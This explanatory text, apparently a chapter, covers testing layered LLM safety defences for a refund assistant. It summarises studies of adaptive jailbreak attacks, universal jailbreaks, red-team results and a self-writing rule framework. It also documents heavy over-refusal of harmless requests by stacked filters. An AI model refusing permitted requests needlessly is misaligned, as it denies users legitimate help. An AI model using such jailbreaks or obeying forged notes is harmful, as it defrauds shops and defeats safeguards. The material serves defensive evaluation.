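| Mahmud and colleagues, crash safety | 85–98% repaired at the first attempt by strong models, 1–52% by weak ones | – | 0–6% of strong models' first repairs no longer worked, 10–31% of weak models' |
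| Dolcetti and colleagues, unsafe C programs | 89% repaired | – | – |
| Lunghi and colleagues, FDSP with DeepSeek | Working and free of warnings: 10.0% → 53.9% | Secure: 54.3% → 86.8% | Working: 96.3% → 77.6% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, FDSP with Qwen2.5-72B | Working and free of warnings: 19.2% → 47.0% | Secure: 42.0% → 69.9% | Working: 82.6% → 52.1% |
| Le and colleagues, Go bugs, before and after showing the attack | Known attack stopped: 69.4% → 95.2% | Developers' tests passed: 41.9% → 48.4% | Existing tests passed: 100% → 98.4% |
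| Chen and colleagues, rejecting revisions that add warnings | Sequences with more serious warnings: 11.5% → 0% | Sequences with more hidden problems: 12.5% → 20.8% | – |
| Chen and colleagues, full system | Sequences with more serious warnings: 11.5% → 0% | Sequences with more hidden problems: 12.5% → 2.1% | Requested changes completed: 100% → 77% |

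## Testing the assembled pipeline and correcting its failures

Each layer of the refund assistant might do well when the shop tests it alone, but the pipeline could still fail against an attacker who studies it as a whole. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline and tested it on a set of very dangerous requests. A standard attack succeeded 0% of the time, but an attack aimed at the pipeline itself succeeded 71% of the time. It did so even though the filters' thresholds were already strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless prompts, more than most products could tolerate.

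### A test procedure

The shop can test its pipeline in seven steps, using a copy that cannot pay real refunds.

1. Fix the exact configuration and write it down, including model versions, prompts, thresholds, the order of the layers, the repair limit and any fallback model. The same layers in a different order are a different system.
2. Run every attack and every legitimate request against the bare model too. Without this *undefended control*, the shop can't tell an attack that a layer stopped from one that would have failed anyway.
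3. Test each layer alone, then the complete pipeline. Tests of single layers are cheap and reveal which ones do nothing, but they don't measure the whole.
4. Use attackers who know the defences and adapt to them. Include at least two different kinds, and report how many attempts each one had.
5. Repeat the runs at least three times, because attacks and models both involve chance.
6. Grade the results with a judge that is not part of the pipeline, and have people check a sample without seeing its verdicts.
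7. Measure false refusals on legitimate requests that nobody used to set the thresholds.

Alotaibi and Ahmed took all of these steps in an experiment with seven layers. They mainly targeted Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and repeated the work on Llama 2 7B, which is about as old but refuses far more readily. The attackers tried to get the models to answer 100 harmful requests taken from a public benchmark.

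### Three ways to measure joint failure

Two layers can "fail together" in three senses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each separately.

- *Shared vulnerability to separate attacks.* An attacker takes on each layer alone, with prompts tailored to it. If the attacker can get a £400 refund past the input filter and, with different wording, past the output judge, the two layers share a vulnerability.
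- *Failure on the same prompt.* Both layers receive identical text and both let it through. The joint-miss formula given earlier applies to this quantity.
- *Success against the assembled stack.* The attacker adapts to the complete pipeline and has to get past every layer at once. This is what a deployed product faces.

None of these determines the others. The wording that gets a prompt past the shop's input filter may also cause the judge to flag it, so two layers with a shared vulnerability might never fail on the same prompt.

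### Each layer alone

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two automated attackers, A and B, that work in different ways. For each harmful request, A tried a median of 720 candidate prompts and B a median of 24. The table shows results for Vicuna, and each attack figure is based on 300 attempts. The last column covers 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Layer | Attack success, A | Attack success, B | False refusals |
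|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended control) | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for odd surface patterns | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe at a middle depth of the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Probe at an early depth | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |

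The guard classifier provides nearly all the protection against attacker A, cutting attack success from 74% to 3%. The vote over altered copies helps a little, and the other five layers make no detectable difference. But the guard lets through 19% of attacker B's attempts, even though B had a thirtieth of A's budget. The guard classified A's prompts as attacks but many of B's as harmless.

Attacker B succeeded only 22% of the time against the bare model, which makes the 19% less reassuring. Most of the attempts that failed against the guard would probably have failed without it. The comparison slightly understates the guard's effect, because attacks on a layer started from prompts already found against the bare model and continued the search from there.

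The refusal prompt, by contrast, had no effect on attacker A but held attacker B to 7%, the best result of any layer. It also made the model refuse 39% of the harmless prompts. A developer who tested only with A would have kept the guard and dropped the refusal prompt, while one who tested only with B might have done the reverse.

Attacks that don't adapt can be even more misleading. The middle probe caught 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording but none of the prompts that attacker A had adapted to it. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt from one older kind of attack but none of attacker A's.

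### What the undefended control reveals

Attacker A tended to succeed on the same requests when it attacked each layer separately, but this is not strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs of layers that exclude the guard, while two independent runs of the attack on the bare model had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of layers exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is small given that the three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094.

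Most of the agreement therefore comes from the requests, since the model produces some kinds of harmful answer more readily than others. Adjusting for how readily the bare model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation. The same adjustment removed only 34% on Llama 2, so the figure depends on the model. The layers are not independent, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute the dependence to any particular pairing of them.

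The test on identical prompts produced a more misleading result. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 final prompts from all of attacker A's searches and gave every one to every layer. Neither the filter for improbable text nor the early probe blocked any of them, so with either layer the pipeline returned the bare model's answer all 800 times. This gave the two layers a correlation of 1.00, which could be mistaken for evidence of a shared blind spot. Two other layers blocked only 7 and 30 of the prompts, while the guard blocked 786.

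A layer can also block many prompts while preventing few successful attacks. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but most of these would have failed anyway. A team that counted blocks without a control would have credited the probe with stopping hundreds of attacks.

### Where separate tests mispredict the whole

A developer who has tested each layer alone can estimate how often attacks will succeed against the whole stack by counting the harmful requests on which every layer failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the results of direct attacks on the assembled layers.

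| Layers assembled | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Surface-pattern filter and vote over copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

With the guard included, too few attacks succeeded for the comparison to be informative. In all the other rows, the prediction was too optimistic. The six layers together had an attack success rate of 57%, compared with 65% for the best single layer, but the improvement predicted from separate tests was more than twice as large. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

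Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers. Chance probably accounts for much of it, though, because an attack that fails through bad luck in a separate test counts as protection. Their own control makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. If an attack succeeds 74% of the time against the bare model and two runs have a correlation of 0.62, the share of requests on which both runs succeed is:

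*0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67*

Combining the results of two tests with no defence would therefore give a prediction of 67% for a pair of layers that do nothing, when the true figure is 74%. This 7-point error is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs, and it grows with each further test that an attack has to pass. A developer can allow for it by putting repeated undefended runs through the same calculation as the layers.

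### False refusals in the assembled stack

Interaction is a much better explanation for the false refusals. Tested separately, the seven layers refused 60 of the 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled stack refused 83, including all of those 60 and another 23 that no layer had refused alone. The gap was the same in all three repeats, and the test involved no attacker whose luck might vary.

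The extra refusals arise because some layers change the input to others. The refusal prompt alters the model's instructions, and the voting layer replaces the customer's text with several altered copies. The model might answer a harmless question after either change alone but refuse it after both. The probes then read activations produced by the altered input instead of the original request.

The stack did even worse on 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures needless refusals. Based on separate tests, it was expected to refuse 90% of them, but it refused 398 (99.5%). Both sets of prompts are harder than ordinary traffic. At its chosen threshold, the middle probe blocked 1.8% of the general instructions used to set that threshold and 26% of the harmless counterparts. An online shop would see fewer refusals than in these tests, but it shouldn't expect the rate from the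 calibration set either.

The extra layers are hard to justify because they stopped few additional attacks and caused many more false refusals. The guard alone let through 3.0% of attacker A's attempts and refused 26% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers lowered attack success to 2.3%, or two fewer successes in 300 attempts, and raised false refusals to 83%.

### Noise and other limits

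An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. When it judged the same text twice, it changed its verdict 4.7% of the time, so Alotaibi and Ahmed took the majority of five verdicts. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for every layer except the guard. A second grader from another developer judged 167 of the 240 harmful.

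One of the two authors then labelled 618 answers, most of them difficult cases for the grader, without seeing the automated verdicts. The author labelled 494 as harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Using the human labels would raise a layer's attack success by up to 6 points. An error of that size would not overturn the guard's result against attacker A, but it is more than half the spread between the other layers, so their ranking is unreliable.

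Repeating the runs mattered just as much. After two runs on Llama 2, no pair of layers seemed to exceed the correlation for the bare model, which would have confirmed the result on Vicuna. A third run lowered the bare model's correlation so much that no conclusion was possible.

The Llama 2 results also show that strong defences are the hardest to study with this method, because the correlations are informative only when some attacks succeed. The seven-layer stack stopped all 300 attacks on Llama 2, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Without the stack, the model had already refused half of one harmless set and 88% of the other. The experiment covers only two small, old models and single-message attacks, with no tools or prompt injection. The size of its gaps may not carry over to a current product, so the shop has to measure its own.

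### Independent tests in 2026

Outside testers are useful because they can compare products under the same conditions and have no stake in the result. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in July for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tried the same attacks on four models, requesting help in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

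| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks designed by experts | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those designed by experts. The experts' advantage came mostly from better exploiting weaknesses that the random attacks had already found. This suggests that a team without expert attackers can still use cheap automated tests to find its weak points, as long as it doesn't treat their success rate as an estimate of what a skilled attacker could do.

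Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, describes the two zeros as "not a certificate of safety". In February, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had announced that an automated technique could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The announcement does not show that the technique would work on Fable 5, which came out later, in June, but it is a good reason not to rely on fixed attacks.

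The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. In November, the institute warned that the choice of attack strategy can make evaluations of AI monitors misleading, much as the choice between attackers A and B changed how useful the guard appeared.

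### From a failure to a fix

Testing helps only if somebody acts on the failures. UK AISI says its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to concrete fixes. A developer can record each failure, change a layer, rerun old attacks and legitimate requests, and then release the new version.

Suppose a fraudster gets a refund with a forged delivery note that calls the payment a "goodwill credit". The record should contain the customer's message, the note, the configuration in force, every layer's verdict or score, and the action the assistant took. The shop can use it to reproduce the failure and see whether a layer missed the attack, never received the note, or raised an alarm that the software didn't act on, since each of these needs a different repair.

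The record should also state how serious the failure is, so that staff deal with the worst ones first. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses four measures, including how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker and how broad that gain is. For the shop, the equivalents might be the money at risk per attempt and the number of products the trick works on.

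The quickest change would be a rule that blocks any note containing "goodwill", but it would also block honest notes and would stop this fraudster only until the wording changed. A rule that ignores the courier's free text and accepts only the damage code in the courier's own records would take longer to build but would work for any wording. The shop should write several variants of the attack and keep some of them from whoever designs the fix. Otherwise the final test may show only that the fix works on the examples used to design it.

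Teams need to rerun old attacks in every area because a system can improve in one while getting worse in another. In the FAR.AI tests, experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

The shop should treat legitimate requests the same way, rerunning the same ones instead of drawing a new sample. Suppose the old version blocked 50 of 1,000 legitimate requests and the new one blocks 60. With two separate samples, a difference of that size could easily be chance. With the same 1,000 requests, the shop can look at the ones whose outcome changed. If the fix newly blocks 12 and newly allows 2, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the fix made no difference. The shop can also read the 12 newly blocked requests and perhaps find the phrase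 that gets them blocked.

Before the full release, the shop can run the new layer on live traffic without acting on its verdicts, as Anthropic did with its probe. If a failure is too dangerous for this delay, the shop can lower the payment cap or send every refund to staff while it tests the permanent fix. After release, the shop adds the forged note and its variants to the set of old attacks for the next round of testing.

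### A pipeline that writes its own rules

*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes the Self-Improving Safety Framework (SISF), which automates much of this cycle. SISF begins with an empty rule layer. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, examines each prompt and answer before the user sees the answer. If it finds a violation, it blocks the answer and passes the case to a second model, GPT-4 Turbo, which writes a new rule. The rule may be a text pattern, or it may block any prompt close enough in meaning to the original attack. It takes effect at once, without anyone approving it or retraining the main model, although staff can switch it off later.

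Slater placed SISF behind Llama Guard 4, a guard classifier from Meta, and tested the pair on 520 harmful prompts. Llama Guard missed 41, an attack success rate of 7.88%. SISF stopped all 41, so the combined rate was 0.00%. The judge caught 36 and the newly written rules caught 5, so most of the improvement came from adding a second judge rather than from learning.

SISF's perfect score on 41 prompts also doesn't rule out occasional misses. If SISF missed 7% of what Llama Guard lets through, it would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 41, and the combined attack success rate at that miss rate would be around 0.6%. The prompts were direct requests in a single message, and no attacker adapted to the defences.

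The stack inherits all of Llama Guard's false positives because SISF never receives the prompts that Llama Guard flags. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 224 of 520 harmless prompts (43.08%), so the combined system's false refusal rate is at least 43%. The rate may be higher, but Slater did not test the combined system on harmless prompts.

SISF looks more practical without Llama Guard. Over five trials with an open model that had no safety training, SISF let through an average of 0.27% of attacks, and its learned rules blocked 4.38% of harmless prompts. The 4.38% seems to exclude the judge's own mistakes. In a separate test, the judge wrongly flagged 8 of 200 safe exchanges, so the whole system probably refuses more than 4.38% of harmless prompts. Slater also used this judge to measure attack success, so an attack that fools the judge can get through without being counted.

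The best evidence that the rules generalise is a test in which Slater let SISF learn from 260 attacks, froze its 159 rules and then tried 260 new attacks. The rules stopped 178 of these (68.5%), the judge stopped 81 and one got through. The rules also blocked 6 of 260 harmless prompts. Only 45 of the 159 rules caught any of the new attacks, so most did not generalise in this test.

The main benefit of learning is speed. The rules take 11 to 15 milliseconds, while the judge takes about a second and requires a call to an outside service. But the rules save time only on the attacks they block. Legitimate requests still have to wait for the judge, so a shop whose customers are nearly all honest would save very little time.

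SISF also puts each rule into force before testing it on legitimate requests. One rule it wrote blocks prompts in which a word such as "hack" or "bypass" comes shortly before "passwords" or "security". That rule would block a customer's question about how to protect an account from people who hack passwords. In a comparison, text patterns alone blocked 5% of harmless prompts, while rules based on similar meaning blocked none but stopped far fewer attacks before they reached the judge.

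Slater points out that an attacker could exploit the learning process by sending prompts designed to produce overly broad rules, until the pipeline turns away honest users. The experiments did not test this. The judge already stops the attacks it recognises, so activating a new rule is not very urgent. The shop could activate each rule only after it passes a rerun of the legitimate requests, and have a member of staff approve any rule that blocks even a few of them.
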